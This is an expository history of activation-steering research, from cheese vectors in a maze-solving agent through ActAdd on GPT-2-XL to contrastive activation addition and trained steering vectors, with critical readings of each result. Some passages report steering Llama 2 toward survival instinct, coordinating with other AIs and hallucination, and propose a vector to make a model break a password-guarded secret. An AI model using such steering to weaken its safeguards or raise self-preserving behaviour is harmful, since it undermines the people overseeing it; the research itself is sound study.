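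The combination mattered to Turner because of its possible implications for larger models. If an experimenter could add each vector strongly or weakly, subtract it strongly or weakly, or leave it out, each vector would have five settings, and ten vectors would give 5^10, or almost ten million, combinations. But the two maze vectors each worked in only one direction, which leaves three settings per vector. Ten such vectors would give 3^10, or about 59,000, combinations.

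### Moving the mouse with one activation

The cheese vector changes thousands of activations, and the team wanted to know which ones mattered. Grietzer looked through the affected channels and noticed that channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is and negative values everywhere else. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less interested in cheese, and nothing else seemed to change.

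Turner then tried to steer the mouse by moving channel 55's positive values. He picked a place on the channel's grid and fixed the activation there at about 5.5, compared with a normal value of around 0.6 at the cheese. This changed one activation out of 32,768. The remaining layers ran as usual, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze.

This edit overwrites an activation, as Bau and colleagues had done in translation networks, whereas the cheese vector is added unchanged at every step. The new value is about nine times the normal one. As with the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, the edit therefore shows that later layers respond to channel 55, but ordinary values of the channel may matter much less.

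The method worked best in the upper part of the maze. A version of the edit that changes all the cheese-tracking channels had no effect in one of the first three mazes that the team generated to test it. The mouse also ignores real cheese in many places, so even a perfect imitation of cheese would fail there.

Grietzer and Turner looked at all 128 channels while moving the cheese around and found eleven whose positive values follow it: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Fixing an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as fixing one in channel 55, while channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The team called these channels "cheese subshards", meaning pieces of whatever makes the mouse seek cheese.

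### Testing what the eleven channels carry

A channel that follows the cheese may carry other information as well, for example about nearby walls. The team's hypothesis was that the eleven channels affect behaviour only by passing on where the cheese is. To test it, they used resampling, which replaces some activations with the values they have for a different input:

1. Run the network on a second maze and record the eleven channels.
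2. Run it on the first maze, and halfway through, overwrite the eleven channels with the recorded values.
3. Compare the resulting action probabilities with the normal ones at every square.

If the hypothesis is right, a second maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference, however different its walls are. A second maze chosen at random, where the cheese is usually somewhere else, should change the mouse's behaviour. As a control, the team did the same with eleven other channels chosen at random. Averaged over 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by these amounts:

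| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others, as predicted. However, Turner found the results weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. If it were exactly true, the 0.88% would be zero, but it is 70% of the 1.26% and larger than either number for the control channels.

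The team had two explanations. First, they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the actions, so any change to them shows up more. For example, channel 55 alone gave 0.18% and 0.31% in the two conditions, while channel 52, chosen at random, gave 0.06% in both. Second, the average covers every square in the maze, so many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at squares where the mouse has to choose. The first explanation accounts for the comparison with the control channels, but the exact hypothesis still fails, because even a very influential channel should make no difference if it carries only the cheese's position and that position stays the same.

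A later test by Mini and colleagues dealt with the problem of averages by checking, in 200 mazes, whether resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square alone. It did so in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is much better evidence that the channels mainly carry the cheese's position. As Mini and colleagues acknowledge, the 11% result shows that the channels also carry something else that matters, though not much.

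In some of their examples, the mouse behaved as if the cheese were where it had been in the second maze. If that place was near the top-right corner, the mouse went there. If it was far from the corner, the mouse ignored it and went towards the corner, as it usually does with real cheese there.

### How far the mouse can be redirected

The first retargeting results were a handful of animations. In October 2023, Mini and colleagues measured the effect for every square in 100 mazes. Their score for a square is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it,

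score = (p1 × p2 × ... × pt)^(1/t)

where p1 to pt are the probabilities of taking the right action at each of the t steps. If a path has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.52. The root makes short and long paths comparable.

The researchers took the cheese out of the mazes and then fixed an activation for each target square in turn. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct path, not a success rate. For a square ten steps away, a score of 0.647 means the probability of going straight there is 0.647^10, or 1.3%. With a score of 0.695, it is 2.6%. The success rate is higher because a mouse that hesitates or takes a wrong turn may still arrive, but we can't calculate how much higher from the score.

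Editing seven of the channels gave a score of about 0.9 for squares on the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner, but less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that route. The edit still raised the score at every distance. On average, the mouse was harder to redirect in large mazes, perhaps because they have more squares far from its usual route. The team had initially thought the opposite, based on individual examples.

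Mini and colleagues also placed real cheese on each square without editing the network. This drew the mouse more strongly than any of their edits, so they concluded that the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found. Together with the eleven overlapping channels, this suggests that no single part of the network is responsible for seeking cheese. Changing one activation can therefore redirect the mouse, but removing that activation would hardly stop it from finding the cheese.

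### Later work on the same network

The eleven channels are halfway through the network, and the team admitted that they didn't understand how the later layers use them. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project from the ARENA training programme, started instead at the last convolutional layer. It used the same basic method of contrasting two inputs, this time two mazes that differ in a single wall, so that the mouse must go up to get the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed strongly between them. The sum of its activations was high when the path to the cheese led up and low when it didn't.

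In mazes like those in training, where the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 squares, a sum above 30 meant the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high sum at the decision square usually pointed towards the corner, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 does the same for going right. When the cheese was outside the training region and the channel's sum was above 30, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese was in that direction in only 33%.

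To check that channel 121 causes the mouse to go up, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, so that going up was seldom useful, and set the channel to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before. So some of the mouse's misdirected behaviour comes from a part of the network that works well in the training mazes. But in another test, setting 16 important channels to zero did not change where the mouse ended up, which again suggests that the network spreads the information that guides the mouse widely across its channels.

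The researcher hypothesizes that many components each push the network toward moving in some direction, and that the last layers add up these pushes. One reader remarked that this is basically what shard theory describes. It does resemble the bidding between shards, but a channel that signals "up" whether the cheese or the corner lies that way doesn't belong to either goal. By the last convolutional layer, the two goals may no longer be separate enough to weaken just one of them.

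The experimenter who measured the effect of cheese in mazes without inner walls also trained simple classifiers to detect the cheese from the activations. At the cheese vector's layer, a single activation was enough to tell whether the maze contained cheese, but the cheese changed the mouse's direction mainly when the mouse was near it. That fits the idea that this layer represents what is in the maze and later layers determine how the mouse responds. These mazes are very unlike the training mazes, though, so the agent may work differently in ordinary ones.

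Steering an agent by contrast requires two inputs that differ in the right way, and a maze doesn't always offer such a pair. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a small grid with two routes to the goal and aims to make the agent prefer one of them. There is no object to remove from the picture, so the paper's contrast-based methods compare activations from successful trips along each route. The agent stands on different squares along the two routes, so this contrast, unlike the one behind the cheese vector, includes the agent's position as well as the route it has taken.

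### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner immediately thought of language models. This led to his algebraic value-editing conjecture, that additions this simple can deeply change a range of a model's alignment-relevant properties. His example was a "niceness vector", made from prompts that lead to nice answers and prompts that don't.

He thought this might work even if no prompt made the model want to be nice. The model only had to be slightly less opposed to being nice in one situation than in another, because the experimenter could multiply the small difference by a large coefficient. He similarly hoped that someone might one day subtract deception from a model that always reasons deceptively to some extent, though he added in the March write-up that this would probably not work.

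During the project he wrote down probabilities for three narrower claims and updated them twice:

| Claim | First estimate | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as Hilton and colleagues' edit that blinds an agent to buzzsaws | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

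The failed attempts at other vectors lowered the first and third estimates. The second fell because Turner realised that the buzzsaws in CoinRun move around the picture, whereas the cheese stays in one place. This followed directly from Grietzer's hypothesis, since a vector that stops the network from detecting objects at one location is of little use against a moving object.

Turner raised all three probabilities again on 9 March, the one for the claim about language models partly because of related work. After describing the top-right vector, he told readers that they now had the evidence behind his 65% for that claim. Going from 35% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so he was treating the new evidence as more than three times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false.

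That seems generous for the maze results alone. They showed that a network can still work sensibly after someone adds a vector to its intermediate activations, which Turner had good reason to doubt. But both vectors worked largely by changing what the network registered at one place in a picture, and the limited reach of each pixel explains much of why they did so little damage. In a language model, niceness has no single location in a sentence that an experimenter could blank out, and attention can carry information from any word to any later one. The maze results were therefore more reason to try the experiment on a language model than to expect a particular result.

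The probabilities also concern a weaker claim than the conjecture itself. Turner wrote at the time that even if the method could change a language model's values, whether it would do so deeply or reliably was a separate question. In 2024, he said the conjecture seemed true and called it his most successful prediction ever, made on minimal evidence when many of his colleagues didn't believe it.

When Turner published the top-right vector, the team had already begun trying the method on GPT-2 but had not released any results. He again asked readers to make predictions first. He asked how likely it was that at least one vector would work in a language model, whether the method would work better in larger models, and whether it would damage the models' abilities. He also asked them to guess which of four vectors the team would claim to have found: truth-telling, love, accepting death or speaking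 French.

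## May 2023: adding vectors to GPT-2-XL

In May 2023, Turner's team reported that two of the four vectors he had asked readers about worked, one for love and one for accepting death. They failed to find one for speaking French and did not demonstrate one for truth-telling. Turner led the work, and his collaborators were Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini. MacDiarmid produced most of the code and measurements. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and continues whatever text it receives. Trying a new vector usually took a few minutes.

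### The algorithm

The method is the one used in the maze, with a pair of prompts instead of a pair of images. A language model has a residual stream at every token position, so the steering vector in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers for each position of the two prompts. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt with spaces at the end, and the second prompt can also be just a space. Just before the chosen layer, they add the first position of the steering vector to the first position of the user's prompt, the second to the second, and so on. If h+ and h- are the streams recorded for the two prompts and c is the coefficient, then for each position i that the steering prompts cover,

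h'_i = h_i + c(h+_i - h-_i)

and the other positions stay as they were. In the maze, the team had edited the activations at every step of the mouse's walk. Here they edit only the opening words of the prompt, and attention carries the effect to the rest of the text.

They add the vector at the front because the stream at the prompt's last token directly produces the next word. When they added a "wedding" vector to the last word of "I went up to my friend and said", the most probable next words included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer", which fit after "wedding" but make no sense after "said". In samples of 100 completions, wedding-related words averaged 0.70 per completion with the vector added at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end, but many completions in the last group were ungrammatical.

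### "Love" minus "Hate"

The team's best-known vector uses layer 6 and a coefficient of 5. GPT-2-XL reads "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs a space after it. The prompts line up like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | start marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added five times | start marker | Love | (space) | | |
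| Subtracted five times | start marker | H | ate | | |

Every prompt has the same token at position 0, so the subtraction gives zero there. A token's stream contains information only about that token and the ones before it. At position 1, the stream being subtracted therefore holds only an "H", and the model can recognise the word "Hate" only at position 2. In the other prompt, the space at position 2 follows "Love", so attention may have copied something about love into its stream.

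Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With it, the model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team chose this pair as the best of 30 attempts because they wanted a striking change without swearing, so a typical result is less impressive than this famous one. They chose each of their other examples from three attempts.

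The table also shows that the vector is added at the word "hate" in the user's prompt. The team found that a similar vector, "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20, was roughly as long at a coefficient of 1 as the stream it was added to. If the same holds for "Love" minus "Hate", then at a coefficient of 5 about five-sixths of the later layers' input at that position comes from the vector. Some of the effect may then come from masking "hate" rather than from adding love.

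Another of their examples has the same problem. The team turned "I want to kill you because you're such a" into a compliment ("great actor") by adding "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" with a coefficient of 15. These two steering prompts are identical up to the last word, so their difference is zero everywhere except at "praise" and "hurt", which line up with "kill". Masking "kill" can't fully explain the result, because the first six layers could already have copied information about it to later positions. But the team tested different positions only with the wedding vector, so it is unclear how much the masking contributes. The anger vector is cleaner evidence because it made the continuation of "I think you're" abusive even though it was added only at "I" and "think", which are neither friendly nor hostile.

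### Are two prompts better than one?

The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two prompts have in common. Turner and colleagues found that adding "Love" alone gave rather unloving completions, even with a coefficient of 10. In another failed example, they subtracted only a blank from "Love", and the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk". "Love" is one token long, so in both cases they added the vector at "I" but not at "hate". That may explain the failures just as well as the lack of a contrasting prompt does.

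One reader tested the claim by comparing completions without knowing which vector had produced them. He judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, and he judged each more coherent 13 times. Turner answered that the team's evidence came from early tests with other prompts and that he had no experiment to cite. The case for subtracting in GPT-2-XL therefore rested mostly on the team's experience, though the argument for it is sound in principle.

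### The wedding tests

For most measurements, the team used the vector for " weddings" minus a space. When they added it at layer 16 and gave the model the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the probability of "wedding" as the next word rose more than tenfold, making it the most likely, while "game", "movie" and "conference" became less likely. The probabilities of words that fit a wedding as well as any other event, such as "great" and "big", hardly changed.

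Turner and colleagues also added the vector before each of the 48 layers in turn and generated 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said" per layer. At layer 6, which worked best, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The test used one prompt, and the sampling settings allowed only the most probable words, so the 200 completions were probably much alike. Steering with the singular "wedding" at the same layer and coefficient had produced an average of 0.70 wedding words per completion, which means that at most 70% contained one. On other topics, with a coefficient of 2 and GPT-3.5 as the judge, steering raised the share of relevant completions by only about 5 to 20 percentage points, and it did not work for "art".

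A model that writes about nothing but weddings would pass the word-counting test, so the team also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts existing text. For a text of n tokens x_1 to x_n it is

perplexity = exp(-(1/n) Σ ln p(x_t | x_<t))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. The team had GPT-4 write summaries of recent trends in the wedding and shipping industries, then split them into sentences. For each sentence, they divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's, so a ratio below 1 means that steering made the sentence more probable. The ratio should be below 1 for wedding sentences and stay at 1 for shipping sentences. A higher ratio for shipping sentences would mean that the vector had damaged the model's other abilities.

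Adding the vector anywhere except at the very bottom made the wedding sentences more probable. Before layer 9 it also made the shipping sentences clearly less probable, but at layers 10 to 17 it did not. So layer 6, which produced the most wedding talk, did some damage to the model's predictions on other topics. The curves for a description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread had the same shape as the one for shipping. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to do harm, and the team conceded that some of their own demonstrations, which used larger coefficients, probably did harm too.

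### Steering compared with adding a word

A sceptic could say that the vector merely makes the model read an extra word. Adding activations before the first layer with a coefficient of 1 is in fact the same as giving the model a prompt, so steering generalizes prompting. To see whether it does anything different at layer 16, the team compared it with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence:

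| | Wedding sentences | Shipping sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Prepending "weddings" | 0.890 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means that steering raised the average probability (a geometric mean) of each correct token in wedding sentences by a factor of 1/0.875, or 14%. Prepending the word raised it by about as much, 12%. On shipping sentences, steering made almost no difference, but prepending lowered the probability per token by 12% (a ratio of 1.132), which makes a 20-token sentence about 12 times less probable.

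Steering at layer 16 is therefore not equivalent to inserting the word. But the comparison doesn't show that steering is better than prompting. The team said that no sensible person would prompt a model this way, and a normal prompt would be a sentence asking for text about weddings. The result also depends on the layer. Steering before layer 9 damages the shipping sentences just as the extra word does, and the team had already seen on these same sentences that layer 16 does no harm.

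The team also tested another version of the sceptic's idea, that the anger vector's effect comes entirely from the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", and the twenty layers of processing before layer 20 add nothing. An embedding is a token's starting vector in the residual stream. When the team added only the difference between the two embeddings at layer 20, multiplied by ten, the completions were no angrier than usual. Taking the vector from just before layer 2 instead gave some angry completions and some friendly ones. That vector is shorter than the one from layer 20, so they also tried scaling it up by a factor of about 2.9 to match. The scaled vector worked better, but still not as well as the normal one.

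So the layers up to 20 do contribute something. It is less certain that the embeddings contribute nothing, because residual stream vectors are much shorter at layer 0 than at layer 2, and the team did not report scaling up the embeddings to match.

### Random vectors

In the maze network, random numbers of the same size as the cheese vector had left the mouse without a direction, but GPT-2-XL was more robust. A random vector with the same length as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector had no visible effect on the text at a coefficient of 1. At a coefficient of 10, which the team used for the anger vector, the text changed noticeably but stayed coherent. For instance, the model began to refer to Shrek as "she". Over dozens of prompts, the random vector generally changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did.

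The team concluded that the model tolerates noise and responds to particular directions. This is plausible because the cosine between a random vector and any given direction in 1,600 dimensions is typically about 1/√1600, or 0.025, so a random vector hardly pushes the model towards love, anger or weddings. The random vector also had little effect because it changed only two positions near the start of the prompt, neither of which was the position that produces the next word.

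Turner also tried adding only part of the wedding vector, such as the first 800 of its 1,600 entries. He gave a 75% probability that this would fail, because he expected half a vector to point in an extremely different direction. But wedding words became more frequent fairly smoothly as he included more entries, and for one prompt the first 70% worked better than the whole vector. His expectation was too pessimistic. If a vector's length is spread evenly over its entries, the cosine between the vector and its first fraction f is √f, or 0.71 for half and 0.84 for 70%. That doesn't explain why 70% could work better than the whole vector, but a reader suggested that the full vector was too strong for that prompt. Trying smaller coefficients could test this.

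### What did not work

The team spent about an hour looking for a French vector. When they added "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", the model still wrote in English, producing "the 'appelle' is a mare". A reader then did better with the smallest GPT-2 by summing 56 vectors made from sentences that begin in English and end in French. The steered model switched to mostly gibberish that looked like French. Its French was little better when he gave it a French prompt and no vector, and Turner found that GPT-2-XL's French was not coherent either. This fits the first of Turner's three conditions, that steering needs circuitry the model already learned in training.

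The team also failed to make a model follow a conditional instruction, though they could make it mention something whatever the prompt was. They took the sentence "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase aaaahhhh", subtracted "I can say goose", and added the result to a text about geese in New York. The model produced garbled sentences about dying, with a "heeee-oh" in the middle.

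Small changes to the prompts' wording affected how well the vectors worked, for no clear reason. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, even though the two vectors were similar in size. With "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", three completions had tourists going to the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans, respectively. Slight variations on these prompts worked much less well.

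The coefficients were just as puzzling. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000, while "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" reduced the model to fragments at 100. Part of the answer is layer normalization, a step in which GPT-2-XL rescales each stream to a standard length before a layer reads it. Once the vector is much longer than the original stream, making it longer still changes almost nothing:

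normalize(h + cv) ≈ normalize(v) for large c

At a coefficient of 2,000, the model loses whatever the stream contained before, but only at the positions the vector covers. A commenter on the write-up explained that the text can remain sensible if later words don't need the lost information. This may be why the anger vector worked and the wedding vector didn't, though the team said they didn't know the reason. The anger vector covered two tokens near the start of a long prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise, while the wedding vector covered most of "I went up to my friend and said", which left the model with little of the prompt.

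### From the write-up to the paper

In August 2023, the team turned the write-up into a preprint, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, with Gavin Leech as an additional author. The preprint added tests of GPT-2-XL on far more text. On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, the wedding vector improved the model's predictions more for pages that were more about weddings. On ConceptNet, a set of almost 30,000 fill-in-the-gap sentences about general knowledge, the correct word was among the model's top guesses about as often with the vector as without it.

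A revision, which kept the title and added Juan Vazquez as an author, compared the method with others on Meta's models OPT (6.7 billion weights) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). LLaMA-3 came out in 2024, so these tests can't have been in the August 2023 version. In the sentiment test, the model is given the start of a film review and must continue it with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier checks whether it succeeded. Of the other methods, FUDGE uses a trained classifier to adjust the probability of each next word, and PREADD compares the model's predictions with and without an extra prompt. The perplexity columns show how unnatural the text is, as measured with a GPT-3 model.

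| Method | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT with ActAdd | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| OPT with a prompt | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| OPT with PREADD | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3 with ActAdd | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

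ActAdd clearly works here, since it beats the unsteered model in all four comparisons. Turner and colleagues also claim the best result so far for turning negative reviews positive, but that holds only for LLaMA-3, a newer model than the one their rivals used. On OPT, PREADD succeeded more often than ActAdd, though its text was much less natural. For turning positive reviews negative, they write that the only method to outperform ActAdd does so with a large loss of fluency. This is true of PREADD, but their table shows that FUDGE also outperformed ActAdd, with text that was almost as fluent as ActAdd's.

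In the toxicity test, models continue web text that tends to provoke offensive replies, and Google's Perspective classifier scores the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. ActAdd lowered OPT's score from 0.134 to 0.112 and LLaMA-3's from 0.114 to 0.108. Its score on OPT was 8% lower than the 0.122 of the next best method, a variant of PREADD. However, the team took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and there are signs that the test conditions differed. A prompt against toxicity supposedly left OPT with a score of 0.200, worse than with no prompt, and with about six times the perplexity. The comparisons between steered and unsteered models are therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of methods.

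The team later retitled the paper *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, dropping the words "without optimization". They had originally called the technique "algebraic value editing". A reader of the May write-up objected that this name was pretentious because nobody knows what a model's values are, and Turner replied that he was phasing it out for that reason.

The main text of the revised *Activation Addition* also leaves out shard theory. In May 2023, Turner and colleagues had signed as the "shard theory model internals team" and included Schulz's argument that activations determine which shard is active. In the revised paper, they appeal to linear representation instead to explain why the method works. They still express part of the older idea in other words, describing a model's current goal as dependent on context and speculating that steering changes the "currently-active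 (mixture of) goals".

### Topic, tone and goals

Few of the experiments could test that speculation. The wedding vector changed the topic of a text. The vectors for love, praise and anger changed its tone, as did those in the sentiment and toxicity tests. The team also tested a vector made from the word "worst" on reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. It raised the probability of nearly all the reviews, though more for negative ones than positive ones, so it probably also carried information about the type of text. Other vectors changed what the text claimed about the world. After the team added a vector made from "Bush did 9/11 because", the model wrote that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison.

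Two examples come closer to values. The team gave the model a passage whose narrator never wants to die, and added the vector for "Want to die" minus "Want to stay alive". The narrator now called death a part of life, but soon advised readers to accept their fate "as an immortal being". In the other example, a rock is about to hit a child. Unsteered, the model wrote that the rock hit him in the head. With a vector for never talking about people getting hurt, it wrote that the rock "was never talked about". This matches the steering prompt by not describing an injury, but it doesn't suggest that the child escaped injury.

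Even complete success with such prompts would show only a change in what a narrator expresses. The maze experiments tested more, because the mouse had to take a series of steps towards one place or another, and the team could watch it arrive. GPT-2-XL had nothing comparable to pursue. Turner was unsure whether the results meant that activation additions could turn a model's priorities on and off, or only make superficial changes to its style.

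The team described an experiment, suggested by Tristan Hume, that could tell these apart. Someone would instruct a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, check that it does so, and then add a vector for "I can't keep secrets". If the model then revealed the secret in many different situations, the vector would have overridden something the model had been doing reliably. Turner estimated a 65% chance that a competent team would achieve this within eight months of work. The experiment would not work on GPT-2-XL, which does not follow instructions reliably.

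## From 2023 to 2026: steering vectors tested against other methods

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether steering can change how an assistant behaves, which required a model that follows instructions. It used Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chatbot, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. Turner was the last author, and Julian Schulz, who had made the argument from shards to activations, was a co-author. But the main text never mentions shard theory, and it presents the method as a less noisy form of ActAdd.

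### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from multiple-choice questions about a behaviour. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers make two prompts from each question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions,

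v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c+) - a(p, c-)]

where a(p, c) is the residual stream at the answer letter c after question p. While the model writes, they add a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt, so the vector acts on each new word. ActAdd had changed only the opening words of the prompt.

Averaging helps because each pair differs in more than the behaviour. Suppose the difference for question i is s + e_i, where s is the shift that all the questions share and e_i is specific to that question. Averaging over N pairs keeps all of s and, if the e's are unrelated to each other, shrinks the noise they add by a factor of √N, so with 400 pairs only a twentieth of it remains. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues later saw this effect in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, while those from 200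 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99. But averaging can't remove anything that differs consistently between the two groups, as White had found with smiles and gender.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, each on 50 new questions. The numbers below are the average probability that the 13-billion-weight model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The system prompt is an instruction to show that behaviour.

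| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring a smaller reward sooner | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
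| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The steering vector worked better than the system prompt for four behaviours and worse for three. Using both worked better than the prompt alone for five. For sycophancy, the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise. Panickssery and colleagues tried only a few prompts and conceded that better ones might have a stronger effect.

They also finetuned the smaller model on the same questions and had GPT-4 rate its answers to open-ended ones. Finetuning alone raised five of the seven behaviours more than the vector alone did. According to *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, a forum post about the work, Turner had been confident that steering would add to the effect of finetuning, a somewhat controversial claim. It did so in both directions for three behaviours. The vector most clearly outperformed finetuning on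 sycophancy, where the finetuned model had learned to pick the letters of sycophantic answers but did not flatter anyone in free text.

To check whether steering damaged the model, the researchers used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which they reduced to two options per question. Guessing would therefore score 0.5. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding the vectors left this between 0.59 and 0.65, but subtracting them lowered it for six of the seven, to 0.57 in the worst case. The researchers describe the effect as minimal, but the drop to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

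### Questions that move the wrong way

An average over 50 questions can rise while many individual answers get worse. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions from 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's scores for the two answers before conversion to probabilities, and subtracted the score for the other answer from the score for the answer showing the behaviour. They repeated this at seven multipliers of the vector from -1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The line slopes upwards if the vector works as intended.

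In several datasets it sloped downwards for almost half of the questions. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also push about half of the questions each way, so CAA had probably found nothing useful for these datasets. The format caused part of the problem. Some vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was "B", and others when it was "A", even though the researchers had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour.

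The vectors often still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's prompt, though usually less well. They worked best under new prompts when the unsteered model behaved much as it had under the old ones. This is a problem for developers, who most need steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't show by itself.

Braun and colleagues found the same unreliability in 36 datasets. With Llama 2 7B Chat, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. Steering worked well on datasets where the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When the differences point in many directions, their average can represent hardly any of them. This is a statistical form of Turner's third condition, which required a pair of inputs that differ mainly along one useful direction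 d. For some behaviours, the pairs share no such direction.

Braun and colleagues also wrote the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 but steered about equally well. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms that such vectors tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets. So a vector that works isn't necessarily the model's own representation of the behaviour. For example, if the later layers ignore some direction u, adding the steering vector v produces exactly the same text as adding v + u. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that behaviour alone doesn't determine the vector, even when researchers test on many kinds of prompts.

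*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by the model's activations before steering. In the most common type, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. This type made up 30 to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts being steered. The paper's explanation is that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, which would fail Turner's first condition, that the circuitry must already exist. But the model could also be encoding the opposite concept, in which case a larger coefficient might help. Another 10 to 27% of failures occurred where small disturbances had large and unpredictable effects on later layers.

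### Training the vector

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao, Zhang and colleagues argued that the activations CAA records may not reflect the behavior it is meant to capture. In one CAA training question, a user finds buried gold and asks whether to keep it secret. The researchers appended "(A)", the greedy answer, added CAA's wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 continue. The model replied that it could not recommend claiming the gold without telling anyone, so the activations at the letter "A" came from a model that was about to contradict that answer.

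Their solution was to train the vector on whole responses. The method is called BiPO, or BiDPO in Turner's later work, and it adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of finetuning a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For a question with a wanted response r_T and an opposite response r_O, it minimizes

loss = -ln σ(dβ [ln(P'(r_T)/P(r_T)) - ln(P'(r_O)/P(r_O))])

P is the unsteered model's probability for a response, and P' is the probability after adding dv to the activations at one layer. For each batch of examples, the program randomly sets d to 1 or -1. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^-x), and β is a constant.

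Suppose β and d are both 1, and adding v makes the wanted response four times as probable and the opposite response half as probable. Then the bracket is ln 8, σ is 8/9 and the loss is 0.12, compared with 0.69 for a vector of zeros. Gradient descent changes v to lower the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. When d is -1, the loss is low only if subtracting v has the reverse effect, so the training pushes v to work in both directions, which neither of the two maze vectors did.

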